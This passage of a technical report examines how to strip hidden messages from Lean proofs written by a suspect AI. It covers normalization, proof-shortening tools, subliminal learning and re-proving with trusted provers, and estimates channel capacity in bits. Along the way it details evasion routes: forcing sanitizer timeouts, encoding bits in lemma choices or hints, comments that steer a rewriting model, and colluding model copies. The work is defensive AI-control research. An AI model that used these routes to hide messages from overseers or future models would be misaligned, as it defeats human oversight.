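The sanitizer can block this loop by never simplifying `cast` or the more basic equality rule behind it. But then the AI can wrap any proof in a `cast` that changes nothing, and each wrapper encodes one bit. As a compromise, the sanitizer can remove a `cast` only when its evidence is literally `rfl`. This still blocks the loop, because the loop's evidence comes from an axiom.

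### Time limits and fallbacks

A sanitizer for Lean needs a limit on how long it works on a proof, and its designer has to decide what happens when a proof reaches the limit. If the sanitizer releases the proof unnormalized because the kernel has already accepted it, the AI can turn normalization off. The AI could make the sanitizer reach its limit by adding `delta omega` to the specimen, and the sanitizer would then release the original term with all 80 bits intact.

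The sanitizer would have 2^30 possible outputs for proofs it finishes normalizing and about 2^80 for those it doesn't. The channel's capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the sum, would be almost exactly 80 bits, so normalization would remove almost none of it, even if every honest proof finished in time.

Applying the fallback to one lemma at a time has the same weakness. If the sanitizer normalizes the 12 helper lemmas separately and leaves any that reach the limit unchanged, the AI can choose which ones reach it. That choice alone can encode 12 bits, in addition to whatever the unchanged lemmas contain. Releasing the partly normalized term is no better, because the AI can put the endless part where the sanitizer will reach it first, leaving the detours after it intact.

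The safe response is to refuse the proof. This adds only one possible outcome to the 2^30 others, so the capacity stays at almost exactly 30 bits. The user loses some honest proofs, though Aryal's figures suggest that few ordinary ones would reach a generous limit. The user could ask for another proof after a refusal, but each refusal sends a further signal, so the number of attempts should be limited too.

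The limit should count rewriting steps instead of seconds, because with a time limit the same proof might pass on a fast computer and fail on a busy one.

Finally, the sanitizer has to run the kernel on the normalized term, and this can fail even if every rewriting step was correct. Felicissimo and colleagues note that Lean's step limit makes its equality check non-transitive. Lean may accept that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The sanitizer should reject a proof that fails this final check, for the same reason it rejects one that takes too long.

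### Stronger canonical forms

Normal proofs can still differ in the order of steps that don't depend on each other. Suppose a proof uses two hypotheses, `a ∨ b` and `c ∨ d`, and has to consider both cases of each. It can split either hypothesis first. Neither version contains a detour, so the choice carries one bit. Logicians have developed several kinds of proof that don't record this order.

| Canonical form | How it works | Where it works |
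|---|---|---|
| Multi-focused proofs | Groups independent steps and performs them together | Parts of linear logic |
| Proof nets | Draws the proof as a graph of links between matching parts of the theorem | Parts of linear logic |
| Combinatorial proofs | Represents the proof as a map between two graphs, with no inference rules | Several propositional logics, and first-order logic without equality |

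In linear logic, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. *Cut Elimination in Multifocused Linear Logic* (2015) traces multi-focusing, a way of writing these proofs, to a 2008 paper by Chaudhuri, Miller and Saurin.

Proof nets work best for the multiplicative part of linear logic, which has only the basic forms of "and", "or" and "implies". There, the net only has to record which occurrences of each letter in the theorem belong together. Acclavio, Heijtjes and Hughes (2026), in *Canonical Proof Nets for Intuitionistic Multiplicative Linear Logic*, explain that even adding units, which are constants such as "trivially true", makes this difficult. No kind of proof net for the extended logic can be canonical, quick to construct and quick to check unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal, which few computer scientists expect. They show that the intuitionistic version of the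 same logic, which drops some classical rules, does not have this problem, and they construct efficient canonical nets for it.

Combinatorial proofs cover more familiar logics. Hughes introduced them for classical propositional logic in *Proofs Without Syntax* and showed that a computer can check them in polynomial time. In *Combinatorial Proofs and Decomposition Theorems for First-order Logic*, Hughes, Straßburger and Wu (2021) list extensions to intuitionistic, modal and relevant propositional logics and develop the version for first-order logic without equality. Proofs from quite different systems can translate to the same combinatorial proof, but Hughes, Straßburger and Wu write that logicians still lack a satisfactory account of when two first-order proofs are the same.

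No one appears to have found a comparable form for the whole of Lean's logic, which also has equality, induction and functions that take propositions as inputs. Such a form would probably not eliminate the choice in the binary-string theorem. In linear logic, a proof of that theorem would have to use `f` and `g` exactly once each, so only `f (g x)` and `g (f x)` would remain, and their proof nets are different, which still leaves one bit. Lean lets a proof use `f` and `g` any number of times, so merging all the strings would require a rule that treats different arguments as the same, not just different ways of writing one argument.

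## Shortening and rewriting the proof with automatic tools and language models

After normalization, the specimen proof still carries 30 bits in its choices between library lemmas. A program that looks for shorter proofs can replace one library lemma with another, swap tactics or drop a whole line of argument, provided the theorem still follows.

These programs work in a loop:

1. A tool proposes one or more new versions of the proof.
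2. Lean checks each version, and the program discards any that fails or changes the theorem.
3. The program keeps the best valid version, usually the shortest, and starts again from there.

The tool can be an unreliable language model, because the check catches its mistakes. The loop ends when the program reaches a limit on time or attempts.

Researchers built these systems to make proofs shorter, clearer and faster to check, and did not measure whether hidden messages would survive the rewriting. AI provers tend to write long proofs because their training rewards only correctness. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions an AI's solution to a 2025 Olympiad problem that runs to 4,357 lines of Lean, 16 times as long as the informal version.

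### Training a model to shorten proofs

ProofOptimizer is a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues started from 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round of training, the model proposed four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean checked which ones were valid. If the shortest valid one was at least 20% shorter than the original, it became a training example. Gu and colleagues trained a second version of the model with reinforcement learning instead, using the fraction of the proof it removed as the reward.

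To shorten a new proof, a simple program first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then proposes 64 versions in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more, starting each round from the shortest valid proof so far. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Test set | Proofs | Mean length before | Mean length after | Mean reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (mostly school competition problems) | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
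| PutnamBench (university competition problems) | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

Longer proofs are harder to shorten. The Olympiad solution went from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, even with many more attempts.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether shortened proofs make better training data. They trained one copy of their base model on original proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and another on shortened proofs of the same problems, averaging 85 tokens. The second copy did 2% better on miniF2F. They call this result preliminary, but it gives developers a reason to train future models on rewritten proofs.

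### Shortening with general-purpose models

*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model without further training. The system stores 9,237 strategies for shortening proofs, each drawn from pairs of long and short proofs. It cuts the input proof into segments and looks up strategies that suit each one. The model then plans the changes, makes them and repairs any that Lean rejects. The next table compares *Lean Refactor* with ProofOptimizer on the same starting proofs.

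| System | Reduction on miniF2F | Reduction on PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | 87.90% | 57.20% |
| Lean Refactor without its strategies | 83.44% | 62.03% |
| Lean Refactor | 88.40% | 70.38% |

On four research libraries, Lean Refactor shortened proofs by only 20–34%. A shorter proof can also take longer to check. When the system optimized only for length on miniF2F, checking time roughly doubled on average, because a few short proofs relied on very slow tactics.

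In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite proofs toward a goal the user chooses: fewer tactics, fewer lemmas cited by name, or more independent parts. A sanitizer should avoid the last goal, because splitting a proof puts back the kind of intermediate results that normalization removes.

*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes a two-stage system from the Swiss university EPFL. First, a language model searches for better proofs. The second stage uses no language model and applies sixteen clean-up passes in a fixed order. One pass tries nineteen standard tactics, others delete unneeded facts or prune lists of lemmas, and one normalizes proof terms.

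Their score is the average of three percentages: how much shorter the proof is, how much less work Lean needs to process it, and how many of the required Lean versions accept it. Over 60 problems, the model's search reached a mean score of 82.07. The clean-up improved 28 of the proofs and raised the mean to 82.18.

A sanitizer's designer would prefer the fixed passes because they don't require a language model to read the suspect proof. But Milikic and colleagues applied them only after the model had done most of the shortening, so the small gain doesn't show how well the passes would work alone.

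### Why the starting proof still matters

A shorter proof has less room for a message. If each token could be any of 1,024 words, it could carry ten bits. Shortening a proof from 1,468 tokens to 811 would then reduce the longest possible message from 14,680 bits to 8,110, and shortening one from 334 tokens to 75 would reduce it from 3,340 bits to 750. The real capacity is much lower, since most sequences of words aren't valid proofs.

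Within that limit, capacity depends on how many different short proofs the AI can get these programs to output by varying the proof it submits. The programs only improve the proof they receive, so different starting proofs may lead to different results.

The shortening program leaves any proof it can't improve unchanged, so the capacity is at least log₂ of the number of such proofs. To get a message past the program, an AI could look for these proofs by running the program on its own drafts. For the EPFL system, this requires only the released code and a publicly available model.

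Some choices don't affect length at all. Suppose `h` is a proof that one natural number is less than another, and the claim is that it is less than or equal to it. Both of these lines work:

```lean
exact Nat.le_of_lt h
exact le_of_lt h
```

Milikic and colleagues' program counts each lemma name as one token, so both lines have three tokens. If they also take about the same work to process, the program keeps whichever line the AI wrote, and the choice still carries one bit. The specimen's 30 choices between library lemmas could all be like this one, and shortening would then remove none of its 30 bits.

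The EPFL system also accepts a change only if it raises the score by more than 0.02 points. Saving one token in a proof of t tokens raises the score by 100/(3t), which is more than 0.02 only if t is below about 1,667. In a proof as long as the Olympiad solution, a change has to save at least 22 tokens, unless it also reduces Lean's work. The AI could therefore encode bits in optional steps whose removal would raise the score too little for the system to accept it.

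A rewriting model might sometimes swap a lemma at random, but if it did so 10% of the time, the 30 choices could still carry about 16 bits.

A fixed rule for ties would work better. When the program finds two lemmas that work equally well, it could always use the one that comes first alphabetically. It could also run `exact?`, Lean's search for a lemma that proves the current claim, and always accept the suggestion. One of the EPFL passes already uses this search, but keeps the suggestion only if it raises the score. If such rules settled 20 of the specimen's 30 choices, 10 bits would remain.

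### Counting the distinct results

No one appears to have measured how much the final proof depends on the starting proof, which a sanitizer's user needs to know. The comparison between Lean Refactor and ProofOptimizer gives only indirect evidence, because it tested different programs on the same PutnamBench proofs. Lean Refactor reached shorter versions on average, so ProofOptimizer must often have stopped before the shortest proof.

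A direct test would take one theorem and many different proofs of it:

1. Collect about 1,000 valid proofs from several AI provers and human authors, and add versions with deliberate variations, such as different lemmas or a different overall strategy.
2. Shorten each one with the same program, the same settings and the same random seed.
3. Standardize the names and layout of the results and normalize their terms, so that trivial differences don't count.
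4. Count the distinct results, and compare this with the count when the shortening step is left out.

If the 1,000 proofs led to 40 distinct results, the capacity would be at least log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. The test can only give a lower limit, and with 1,000 proofs this limit can't exceed ten bits. Even if all 1,000 proofs led to the same result, a hostile AI might find a starting proof that leads to a different one. The test should therefore include proofs found by deliberately searching for ones the program can't improve.

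The 19 Lean proofs that Nikolaou compared would do for a first trial.

### When the rewriter reads the suspect proof

A language model that rewrites a proof has to read it, so the AI's message might influence the rewriter before it reaches anyone else. For example, the AI could add a comment telling the rewriter to keep certain lemmas because other files depend on them. The rewritten proof would still be valid, so Lean would accept it.

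The existing systems give their models a lot of text to read. Ahuja and colleagues show the model the original proof, documentation comments on the lemmas it cites, and a plain-English summary that another model wrote from the proof. Milikic and colleagues' model can also run commands and search the web, and it made 37 web requests during the search. Milikic and colleagues stop the model from changing the evaluation files, but a sanitizer should not give web access to a model that is reading a hostile file.

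The sanitizer should therefore remove comments and the AI's own names before giving the proof to any model, and do so again afterwards, because the rewriter may add its own. Shortening can't replace this step, because Gu and colleagues' measure of length ignores comments and line breaks and doesn't penalize long names. In the original specimen, comments, layout and names make up 8,724 of the 8,933 bits, and a program can minimize this measure without changing any of them.

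A model from another developer is a better rewriter than a copy of the AI that wrote the proof. Even with comments and names removed, a copy might recognize a pattern in the lemmas and preserve it, or add a message itself.

Gu and colleagues trained their model further on the test proofs while it was shortening them, which raised the average reduction in proof length on miniF2F from 63.6% to 72.5% with a single attempt per proof. A sanitizer should not do this, because the suspect AI's proofs would then influence the rewriter.

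### Traits that pass through training data

Rewriting also has to stop messages meant for a future model that trains on the proofs. The main evidence that such messages could work comes from subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before this training. Harmful tendencies also passed through number sequences in the same way.

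*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested paraphrases, which are closer to what a rewriter produces. The teacher, a version of GPT-4.1 nano told to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences several times each. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and the student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, this student chose the animal than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

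| Animal | Sentences about other things | Sentences criticizing the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

A student could thus come to like dolphins from sentences that describe them as vicious bullies. The trait came from the model that paraphrased the sentences, so the experiment is a reason to choose the rewriter carefully. It doesn't test whether a neutral rewriter would remove a trait that the original author had introduced.

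In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found the effect in many other kinds of filtered text, including step-by-step solutions to maths problems and summaries of news stories. Its strength varied widely. With summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

Other experiments show that the effect is fragile. Most of them use LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of new weights, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At rank 32, a student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when it had the same opening instructions in training and testing, against 8.9% for an untrained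 model. When the researchers removed the instructions for the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. In their experiments, the effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no effect from full training in any of the three models they tried. They trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in this direction, which slightly changes even the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift by imitating those numbers. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

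It is unclear how far these limits apply to commercial models. Gisler and colleagues trained theirs through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

If training on the data doesn't change a student model's behaviour, that doesn't prove the data is clean either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instructions from the teacher's output, even when that output hardly changed the student's behaviour.

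### What carries over to formal proofs

No one appears to have tested subliminal learning with formal proofs. The closest evidence, from code and maths solutions, suggests that a correctness check would not stop the effect. A model could pass on a trait through its choice among valid proofs, just as traits passed through the choice among faithful paraphrases.

Developers may also meet the main condition unintentionally. If a company trains its next prover on proofs from its current one, and both come from the same original model, the student and teacher are as closely related as in the experiments. Whether the trait passes to the student would then depend on the training method, and full training might prevent it.

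The number of proofs matters more here than the capacity of each one. The experiments typically used 10,000 examples, and 10,000 proofs with 30 bits each could carry 300,000 bits. A sanitizer that is adequate for one published proof may therefore be too weak for a training set. If the sanitizer released the same proof of each theorem regardless of what the AI submitted, the AI's choice of proof could not influence the student. The rewriter could still pass on its own traits, so it and the student should not be built from the same base model.

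Egan and colleagues propose a defence for the training stage. They train copies of a model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher and look for a change that all the copies share. Subtracting that change from a student removed its animal preference with little loss of skill, and they did not need to know the trait beforehand. They tested this on only one model, using LoRA.

An experiment with proofs could follow the same design as the ones with numbers. A teacher model with a known preference would write 10,000 proofs. Separate groups of student models would train on the originals, on versions with standard names and no comments, on normalized versions, and on versions that a neutral model had shortened. A control group would train on proofs from a neutral teacher. Comparing the groups would show which step, if any, stops the preference from passing to the students.

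## Discarding the proof and proving the theorem again with a trusted prover

Normalizing and shortening both start from the AI's proof, so some of the AI's choices can survive in the result. A sanitizer can instead discard the proof and have another program, the trusted prover, prove the theorem again. Because the kernel checks the new proof, users don't have to trust that the prover is correct, only that the suspect AI has not influenced the prover's search.

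### Proving the theorem from its statement alone

In the strict version, the trusted prover gets the user's statement of the theorem, the trusted library, fixed settings and a fixed random seed. Unlike a model that rewrites the AI's proof, it never reads that proof, so its output is the same whichever proof the AI submits. The residual capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This step removes the specimen's last 30 bits, and would remove all 8,933 even if the sanitizer had skipped every earlier step.

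The fixed seed helps other people rerun the prover and get the same proof, but exact repetition is difficult in practice. In *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025) could not make their tests of Isabelle's main proof-finding tool entirely reproducible, because some steps are not deterministic and the tool uses time limits. Randomness alone can't carry the AI's message, but the AI might influence a time limit. If its code runs on the same computer, it can slow the prover down and change which proof the prover finds first. The sanitizer should count search steps instead of seconds and run the prover on a separate machine.

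The AI's work can also reach the prover in a less obvious way, through the tools that select lemmas for it. The selector in LeanHammer, a proof-finding tool for Lean, automatically considers lemmas from the user's current project, which would include any helper lemmas the AI left there. One of Isabelle's selectors learns from earlier proofs, and Bartl and colleagues reset it before each test run. A sanitizer should reset it too, and should keep the AI's earlier proofs out of the trusted library.

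In the strict version, the AI's proof serves only to show that the theorem has a proof, so the user knows that a long search is worthwhile. This conveys at most one bit.

If the trusted prover fails, the user can release nothing or fall back on the AI's normalized proof, with its 30 bits. This fallback is safer than the one for proofs that never finish normalizing, because the AI can't trigger it by submitting an awkward proof. The trusted prover's success depends only on the theorem's statement.

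The main difficulty is that where strict re-proving works, the user hardly needed the AI's proof in the first place.

### Why a short proof can be hard to find

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, even when a short proof exists. Complexity theorists have proved a precise version of this for Resolution, a simple proof system that many automatic provers build on. Its main rule lets a prover conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C".

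*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) shows that no program can find a Resolution proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest proof unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas with short Resolution proofs from formulas whose shortest proofs are enormously long.

This result concerns the worst case, and the theorems people care about may be easier. But Resolution handles only a small part of what Lean can express. For a logic like Lean's, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. An exhaustive search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

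In *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean*, Norman and Avigad (2025) report that Canonical, a prover that searches exhaustively, pursued about 1.2 million partial proofs per second on its nine slowest successful problems, with an average of 1.6 ways to continue each one. As a rough estimate, a proof with 50 such steps would be one of about 16 billion candidates, which Canonical could work through in under four hours. A proof with 100 steps would take about seven million years.

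The sanitizer can shorten this search by taking information from the AI's proof, such as a list of useful lemmas, and passing it to the trusted prover. Anything passed on this way is called a hint.

### How Sledgehammer replaces an outside proof

Isabelle users have relied on this kind of re-proving for years. Their tool, Sledgehammer, works roughly as follows:

1. A filter selects a few hundred lemmas from the library that are likely to help with the current goal.
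2. Sledgehammer translates the goal and the lemmas into a simpler logic and passes them to outside provers, such as E and Vampire.
3. If an outside prover finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which lemmas the proof uses and tests whether a smaller set is enough.
4. It usually discards the outside proof and gives the remaining lemmas to `metis`, a less powerful prover built into Isabelle, which searches for a proof of its own.

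In an example from Bartl and colleagues, the filter selects 512 lemmas and E finds a proof that uses three of them. Sledgehammer reduces the three to two, and `metis` proves the goal from those two in 23 milliseconds. The user receives a single line that names `metis` and the two lemmas.

The first version of Sledgehammer tried to translate the outside proof step by step. *Bootstrapping LCF Declarative Proofs* (2017) reports that using the outside provers only to shorten the list of lemmas was sufficient and much easier. Sledgehammer's developers wanted reliable proofs, but this method also destroys any message in the structure of the outside proof. A sanitizer can use the suspect AI in place of the outside provers.

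To measure how often the last step succeeds, Bartl and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals from a public archive of Isabelle proofs. The outside provers solved 3,373 of them. The table shows the results of Sledgehammer's attempts to replace these proofs, normally with one second for each attempt.

| Result | Goals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-line proof from the list of lemmas | 3,128 | 92.7% |
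| One-line proof after filling in the lemmas' variables | 44 | 1.3% |
| Detailed proof based on the outside proof | 37 | 1.1% |
| Failure | 164 | 4.9% |

In the second row, Sledgehammer gave `metis` five seconds instead of one. It then took the values of the lemmas' variables from the proof `metis` found and tried again with those values filled in. In one geometry problem, `metis` did not find a proof within one second using the general lemmas but needed only 50 milliseconds with the specific ones. A sanitizer can safely use this method because the values come from the trusted prover. Values supplied by the AI would be further hints in which it could hide a message.

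The sanitizer should turn off the option in the third row, because such a detailed proof can preserve the AI's choice of steps. It should also avoid replaying the outside proof inside the proof assistant, an alternative that *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) describes.

LeanHammer uses the same approach in Lean, with Zipperposition as the outside prover and Duper as the internal one. Zhu, Clune and colleagues tested it on 500 theorems from Mathlib in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025). When they supplied the lemmas from the human proofs and used only this part of the tool, Zipperposition solved 34.7% of the theorems. Duper failed to re-prove about one in 22 of these.

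An early experiment with Coq, as Rocq was then called, was less successful. *Goal Translation for a Hammer for Coq (Extended Abstract)* (2016) reports on 7,337 problems that outside provers had already solved. One reconstruction method solved about 70% of them and another about 56%. A tactic that used no information from the outside proofs solved about 26%, so strict re-proving would have been enough for at least a quarter of the problems.

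### How many bits a list of hints can carry

Suppose the AI can name ten lemmas from a library of 200,000, and the sanitizer sorts the list so that its order carries nothing. The capacity of the list is

log₂ C(200000, 10) ≈ 154 bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is about 19 characters of text and five times the 30 bits left in the normalized specimen. Passing on such a list could therefore undo part of the earlier work.

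The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the specimen's 30 bits come from choices between lemmas that both work, while most lists of ten lemmas are useless for proving a given theorem. But the AI can name two lemmas that prove the theorem and choose the other eight freely. If the sanitizer then releases a line that repeats the whole list, those eight alone can carry about 126 bits.

The next table shows how the capacity changes with the rules for the list.

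| What the AI can pass on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 10 lemmas from 200,000, in any order it likes | 176 |
| 10 lemmas from 200,000, sorted | 154 |
| 5 lemmas from 200,000, sorted | 81 |
| 2 lemmas from 200,000, sorted | 34 |
| 1 lemma from 200,000 | 18 |
| 10 lemmas from a trusted list of 1,024, sorted | 78 |
| 10 lemmas from a trusted list of 32, sorted | 26 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Shortening the list has limited benefit, since even two lemmas can carry more bits than the normalized specimen. These figures are upper limits, because the released proof can carry fewer bits if many lists lead to the same proof.

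**Deleting unused lemmas** removes much of the rest. The sanitizer first keeps only the lemmas that the trusted prover's proof uses. It then tries removing each remaining lemma in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and leaves it out if the prover still succeeds. Finally, it runs the prover again with the shortened list, because a lemma that does not appear in a proof can still affect which proof the prover finds.

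If two lemmas remain and the AI could have chosen each from 30 that work equally well, there are 900 possible lists, enough to encode 9.8 bits. Sledgehammer already tests smaller sets of lemmas to make its proofs simpler and faster. *Magnushammer* (2023), which skips the outside provers and gives its selected lemmas directly to Isabelle's tactics, typically produces longer lists.

**A trusted ranking** limits which lemmas the AI can name. A separate program ranks the library's lemmas using only the theorem statement, and the AI picks from the top of the ranking. This excludes some lemmas the proof needs. The best ranking program that Zhu and colleagues trained put an average of 72.7% of the lemmas in the human proof among its top 32. A longer list would miss fewer lemmas but give the AI more choice.

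Zhu and colleagues also found that LeanHammer proves more theorems with better hints. The full LeanHammer proved 30.1% of the 500 theorems when its own selector chose the lemmas, and 41.0% with the lemmas from the human proofs. Hints from an AI's proof might help about as much if that proof is similar to a human one.

A sanitizer can also replace a small hint with more computing. A ten-bit hint distinguishes 1,024 options, and the sanitizer can try them all in a fixed order and keep the first that works, without any input from the AI. LeanHammer took an average of 6.6 seconds per theorem, so 1,024 attempts would take just under two hours. Trying every choice of ten lemmas from a trusted list of 32 would take about five days on 1,000 processors. Accepting a hint from the AI is therefore only worthwhile if it contains too many bits for the user to search through.

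If the hints don't lead to a proof, the sanitizer must reject the AI's proof, because the AI can deliberately choose hints that fail. The sanitizer also rejects the AI's proof when normalization reaches its limit.

### Proof outlines

A list of lemmas is often not enough for a long proof. An outline helps more, because it divides the theorem into intermediate claims that the trusted prover can prove one at a time. *Thor* (2022) includes an Isabelle proof that √2 is irrational. The proof's author writes only the claims, such as b ≠ 0 and then b² ≠ 0, and calls Sledgehammer after each one.

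Outlines also make up for weaknesses in the provers. *HybridProver* (2025) notes that Sledgehammer is good at short proofs but not at induction, so an outline may have to set up the induction. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls Sledgehammer's performance on the paper's tasks far from satisfactory, but Sledgehammer could often complete a proof after a search program had simplified the goal.

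Intermediate claims are a problem for a sanitizer because, although they are in a formal language, the AI can choose what to write in them. Suppose the theorem says that a sequence of whole numbers has an upper bound, and the sequence's largest term is 100. The proof has to name a bound, and any number from 100 upwards will do. An AI that names a 30-digit number can hide more than 99 bits in it. Neither deleting unused claims nor normalization removes the number, because the proof uses it.

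The sanitizer can try smaller numbers in a fixed order and keep the first one that works, which in this example would be 100. It can also try deleting each claim and normalize the ones that remain.

A stricter rule would limit the length and vocabulary of each claim. If a claim must consist of six symbols from a list of 20, there are at most 64 million possible claims, so each can carry at most 26 bits. Five such claims in a chosen order could still carry 130 bits, and useful claims are often much longer than six symbols.

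A trusted selector, rather than the AI, can choose the lemmas for each step based on that step's intermediate claim, so only the outline can carry a hidden message.

### Which provers could do the work

The success rates below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the provers. The third column shows what help each prover received beyond the statement and the library.

| Prover | Test | Help | Solved |
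|---|---|---|---|
| LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems | None | 30.1% |
| LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems | Lemmas from the human proofs | 41.0% |
| LeanHammer | Theorems from six other Lean projects | None | 20.7% |
| LeanHammer | Theorems from six other Lean projects | Lemmas from the human proofs | 26.1% |
| Canonical | 74 statements from a beginners' game | Hand-picked lemmas | 84% |
| Duper | 74 statements from a beginners' game | Hand-picked lemmas | 61% |
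| Aesop | 74 statements from a beginners' game | Hand-picked lemmas | 36% |
| Sledgehammer | 5,000 Isabelle goals | None | 63% (one-line proofs) |

Zhu and colleagues gave LeanHammer up to 300 seconds per theorem. Almost all the theorems it solved have human proofs of one or two lines, usually with at most eight lemmas. It is therefore suited to filling small gaps in a proof outline, but would rarely replace a long proof on its own.

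The 74 statements come from the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to prove basic facts about arithmetic. Norman and Avigad gave Canonical 15 seconds for each statement, and it found its 62 proofs in 51 seconds altogether. Duper and Aesop solved none of the problems that need induction. Duper could prove that two long sums with the same terms in a different order are equal, but Canonical failed to.

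Canonical is useful in a sanitizer because it searches only for proof terms in normal form, so its output contains no detours. It also uses only the lemmas it receives and the definitions that the statement needs, while Aesop and Duper often bring in others. On problems that both solved, Canonical's proofs were on average 251 times shorter than Duper's. But Canonical searches on several processor cores at once, which could change the proof it finds first, so a sanitizer should probably run it on one core.

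A smaller version, Canonical-min, is easy to inspect. Norman and Avigad (2026), in *Implementing Dependent Type Theory Inhabitation and Unification*, print all 185 lines of its main code. Canonical-min solved all 31 problems in a new benchmark within 60 seconds each, while the best of three older tools solved eight. They chose problems that suit this kind of search and supplied the facts needed for each one. The result shows that a small prover can be effective on suitable problems, but the benchmark doesn't measure how it would do on ordinary Mathlib theorems.

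Lean's built-in tactic `grind` is another candidate. It collects facts about a goal, combines them and looks for a contradiction, much as some outside provers do. It needs no outside program, so it is easier to run under fixed conditions. Because `grind` can use lemmas that an author has tagged for it, the sanitizer must run it without the AI's file.

Older figures for other proof assistants fall in a similar range. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) reports that Sledgehammer proved 48% of 1,240 goals in an early test. *QED at Large* (2020) gives 44.5% for a similar tool on Coq's standard library, about 40% for HOL Light and up to 70% for Isabelle. It warns that such tests on finished libraries don't reflect how well the tools work in projects that are still changing.

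Neural provers can solve much harder problems. In September 2026, Axiom Prover led Lean's public leaderboard for difficult formalization problems, with 264 solved. Participants submit their own solutions, so this number doesn't measure what the prover could do with a fixed seed and fixed compute. It is also harder to show that a neural prover is free from the suspect AI's influence.

### When a second neural model counts as independent

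If the trusted prover is a copy of the suspect AI that sees only the theorem statement, the suspect AI's choice of proof carries zero bits, but the copy can hide a message of its own. If both have the same aims, they may choose the same message without communicating.

A neural prover therefore has to be independent in its training as well as in its inputs. The suspect AI could have shaped it in several ways:

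- **A common base model.** Two provers that developers built from the same original model may share habits, guess each other's defaults and pass on traits more easily.
- **Training data.** The prover may have learned from the suspect AI's proofs.
- **Code.** The suspect AI may have written part of the prover's software or helped to select its training examples.
- **Material at run time.** The prover may search a library or the web and find something that the suspect AI wrote.

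An older prover has the advantage that it can't have learned from the suspect AI's proofs if its training ended before that AI existed. It may still share a base model with the suspect AI, so the user has to check both when it was trained and what base model it uses. A prover from another company is a good choice only if that company did not train it on the suspect AI's output.

Training two models on Mathlib does not by itself make them dependent on each other, provided people wrote its proofs. The models may prefer the same lemmas, but neither has influenced the other. There seems to be no standard test for distinguishing this kind of similarity from a shared hidden code.

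If an independent prover's weights are public, the AI can still test hints on it in advance, just as it could test drafts on a proof-shortening program. The strict version prevents this because the AI doesn't supply any hints.

Users who are unsure about a neural prover can also apply the earlier cleaning steps to its output. If its proof had the same choices as the specimen, 30 bits would remain after cleaning, so a small symbolic prover is still preferable wherever it can find a proof.

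### Re-proving hundreds of new results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, covered only ten.

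Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the new proofs come with Lean versions and that OpenAI plans to add more. Shortly after the release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 families had formal proofs that a sanitizer could try to replace.

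LeanHammer would probably fail on nearly all of these theorems if it received only the statements. Strict re-proving would need a second model about as capable as OpenAI's and independent of it. OpenAI says an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. At that rate, re-proving 156 main results would take about 470 hours, which a large company could easily afford. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. A second model would therefore not need a large team of agents either, but it might fail to find a proof.

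Information about which problems have a solution would also help the second model. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the first model's success removes more than 3,600 of them from the list.

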